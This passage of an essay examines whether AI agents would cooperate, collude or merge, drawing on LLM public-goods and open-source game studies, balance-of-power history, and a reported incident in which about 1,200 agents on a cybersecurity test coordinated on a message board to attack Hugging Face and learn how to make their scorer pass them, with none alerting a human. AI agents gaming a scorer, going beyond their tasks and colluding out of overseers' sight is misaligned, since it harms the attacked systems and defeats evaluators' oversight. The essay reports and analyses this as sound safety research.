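Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the same of AI. Only a tiny share of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising one fixed goal, so they expect that making an AI an optimiser will take considerable effort. But only a tiny share of possible programs play chess well, and training still finds them. AI companies already put great effort into training models to achieve results, so we can't conclude from the rarity of optimisers alone that training will fail to produce one.

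The researchers also warn about errors in the training objective itself, which their tests were not designed to find. They chose tasks where they believed the objective matched what people wanted. If the objective is wrong, better training could reduce a model's random errors and its departures from the objective, making it pursue the wrong objective more consistently.

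## What groups of AI agents and rival states have done

Even if every model had a consistent ranking of outcomes, two models with different rankings could still fight, trade or merge. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong: they may fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, end up in conflict when their goals differ, or collude when people want them to compete. According to the third claim, optimisers should escape conflict by becoming one agent. Nobody has seen two AI systems merge in this way, but researchers have studied how models behave when their interests differ.

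### Paying into a common pool

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven use the same pool, an agent gets back only 1.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens for each one it puts in, so it earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

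Agents could also join a group whose members had 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target. Each member would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed, assuming nobody spent the extra tokens.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
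| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The models trained to reason at length (o1-mini and o3-mini) contributed less than the others. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, so reasoning did not simply make it more selfish. Its payoff still fell as the setting rose, probably because agents at the high setting punished each other nearly as often as they rewarded each other.

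*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of reasoning by using the same model throughout. In a single-round game with groups of four, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately. Asking it to reflect on its answer cut this rate by 57.7%, and asking it to reason step by step also cut the rate sharply.

Newer models defect even without the extra reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four single-round dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and Gemini did so with reasoning on or off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the right way to do that.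 The results therefore show that newer models follow this instruction more competently, but reveal little about what they would do without it.

### When cooperation pays

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that a selfish player could gain by cooperating. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, in which models that score well become more common.

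| Arrangement | How it works | Mixed group | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Players change partners and see each partner's recent choices | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | Players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan they have all seen | 0.70 | 1.00 |
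| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these arrangements can sustain either full cooperation or universal defection among selfish players. In practice, their results differed widely. Reputation worked worst, and did even worse (0.23) when players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

Newer models did better when an arrangement made cooperation worthwhile. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning each scored about 0.86. So capability seems to reduce cooperation when it lowers a player's score and increase cooperation when it raises that score. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o differs from the newer models in more than capability.

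This is what we would expect if capable agents keep treaties that benefit them. It is not evidence that agents merge, because each player kept its own score and aim. The game also enforced every contract perfectly, whereas two powerful AIs would have to build a way to enforce theirs. Repeated play needs no enforcer and did almost as well after selection, but it relies on the victim of a betrayal surviving to retaliate, and the gunslingers' victims did not survive.

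### Showing each other the plan

Software agents might not need an outside enforcer to cooperate if they could read each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that this makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection, so experiments are needed to find out which outcome agents reach.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play for them. Each program received its opponent's code before it moved. After ten rounds, both agents saw what had happened and rewrote their programs. They repeated this ten times. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, but had different instructions. Some had to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some had to use deception where it helped.

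The researchers then simulated selection among these three types. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depended on the starting mixture, because a population made up entirely of honest agents was stable and so was one made up entirely of deceivers. In the other game, players collected coloured coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour earned one point but took two from the opponent. The plain payoff maximisers took over in this game from every starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that honest agents did well in the prisoner's dilemma because simple rules for returning cooperation are easy to write as programs, whereas the coin game also requires reasoning about space.

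Only one model played, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models would cooperate more. A separate test does show that they read programs better. Models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. After the researchers removed comments and renamed the classes, o4-mini was right 88% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, answering at once, was right 58% of the time. Even a 12% error rate would be high for two AIs deciding whether to merge, and nobody had written these programs to mislead the model. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

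In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy, then either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each of nine strategies would do when paired with each of the others. The winning strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last.

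Cooperation requires little sacrifice in this game. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so receiving one equal split makes up for giving about five. The strategies also had different rules for whom to punish. One took everything from players who were generous to selfish ones, and another took everything from players who exploited generous ones, so each punished the other. Agents that can read each other perfectly may therefore still fight over what counts as good conduct.

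### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

These games gave every agent a separate score and a fixed set of moves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no common leader at the start and no permission to talk to each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

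On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task, and many of the tasks were impossible. One agent set up a message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them. About 700 took part in the attack, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

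The agents divided up the work. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of the work. Agents named owners for shared files, asked others to hold off on changing them and gave each other vetoes. When one owner stopped responding, a second agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. When the original owner returned, it thanked the second agent.

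Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that the group could learn about the scorer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that its task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent appears to have gone ahead. However, the volunteers usually had little to lose, because many believed they had already failed. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

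### One agent, or many near-copies?

The group assigned work, enforced vetoes and sacrificed members, which made it look something like one agent. About 95% of its members ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. The incident therefore shows how quickly near-copies can form a team, but not that agents with different goals, such as a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, would do the same.

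It also complicates Levine's account, in which the agents got the goal of hacking the site from another agent. One agent may have suggested the target, but most of the others already wanted something they hoped to find there. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or dividing up work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

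Still, the agents' interests were not identical, since passing one agent's test did nothing for another's score. An agent could have taken what it needed from the board without giving anything back, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this. Unlike the models in the single-round games, agents often shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks. The models in those games had been told to look after their own points, whereas these agents had no such instruction and were dealing mostly with copies of themselves.

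The group also had weaknesses. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for anyone to veto a risky plan. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then began publishing keys for signing messages, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. On 12 July something outside the group stopped many agents at once, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The group had no agreed successor or common body to carry on the work, so it depended on whichever agents were still running.

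About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, but few seem to have refused. Many were not active on the board during the attack's main phase. Of the 533 active then, over 90% joined, so at most about 53 stayed out, and some of those may not have had time or a reason to join. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept attacking but chose not to shut down the company's machines because of the ethical risks.

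This gives little reason to hope that AI agents will keep each other in check. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. At least once, one agent did stop another. An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But an agent that objected to one method could still take part in the rest of the attack.

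Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search millions of words of transcripts. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

### When states failed to balance

Rival states are a better test of what happens when parties with different goals stay rivals for centuries. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will arm or form alliances to stop any one of them from dominating. If they reliably did so, rivals could check each other for a long time without merging.

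Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined other systems, including those of Assyria, Rome, ancient India and ancient China, and found no general tendency for them to stay balanced. A companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), contains eight case studies of balancing and failures to balance. One chapter is *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System*. In that system, several large states fought each other for more than two centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered its last rival in 221 BC.

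A state that resists a rising power also helps protect the other states under threat. If seven states are in danger, each has a reason to leave the fighting to the other six. The rising power can make this problem worse by offering peace to some states while it attacks the rest, as Qin did.

A political scientist who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory reached a similar conclusion in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about the review. The evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, but there is a case for a weaker one, which still holds that rivalry puts pressure on states but no longer predicts that this pressure leads to a balance of power.

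These cases count against the idea that rivals will reliably hold each other back, but they don't show that rivals merge. Qin conquered the other states, and their rulers had no say in what the new empire would pursue. Some rivals did check each other for generations, which is more than the third claim seems to allow.

### A union and an alliance

States occasionally merge by agreement. England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments until 1707, when both parliaments voted to replace themselves with a single one. Scotland had about a sixth of the combined population and received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8%. It kept its own courts and church and received a large payment. Scotland's vote was only partly free, since England had threatened to cut off much of Scotland's trade if it refused to negotiate.

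Scotland's seats in the new parliament worked like the weights in a joint successor, but they did not stop the larger side from overruling the smaller one, which such a successor is meant to prevent. In 1712 parliament restored the right of Scottish landowners to choose parish ministers. The Scottish church objected, but Scotland's members were too few to stop it. The following year, a motion in the House of Lords to end the union failed by only four votes. The union had combined the two governments, but their people still wanted different things, and in 2014, 45% of Scottish voters voted to leave.

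Rivals have also cooperated against others without merging. In 1884 and 1885 European governments met in Berlin to agree rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African ruler took part. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, an armed movement against foreign influence, and occupied Beijing together. Among the eight, Japan and Russia went to war with each other in 1904, and Britain and France went to war with Germany in 1914.

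China couldn't rely on these rivalries for protection. People who hope to play AIs off against each other might not be protected either, even if the AIs never settle their own disputes. The alliance lasted only as long as its members had a common target, so it is evidence that optimisers can collude, but also evidence against the idea that collusion leads them to merge.

### How far AIs resemble states

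States differ from AIs in ways that affect each of these outcomes. A state can't copy itself. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about AI software, because a developer can train a system once and then run millions of instances. A leading AI could therefore gain many loyal allies in days, whereas a rising state has to win allies one at a time. The AI's rivals could copy themselves just as quickly, but only if they had enough computers.

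States can't inspect each other's intentions either. Britain couldn't verify what Germany's leaders would want ten years later, and those leaders couldn't have bound their successors. AIs might one day be able to prove to each other what they will do, but the agents on the message board couldn't. They knew each other only through messages, and the signatures they later introduced could prove who had sent a message but not whether the sender would keep its word.

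Finally, no state can build a successor that wants only what its founders agreed on. The members of the 1707 parliament had their own interests and could later change the terms. Two AIs might write a fixed agreement into their successor's goals, if they knew how to do that reliably. The history of states can therefore show how rivals behave when they can't truly merge, but not how often they would merge if they could.
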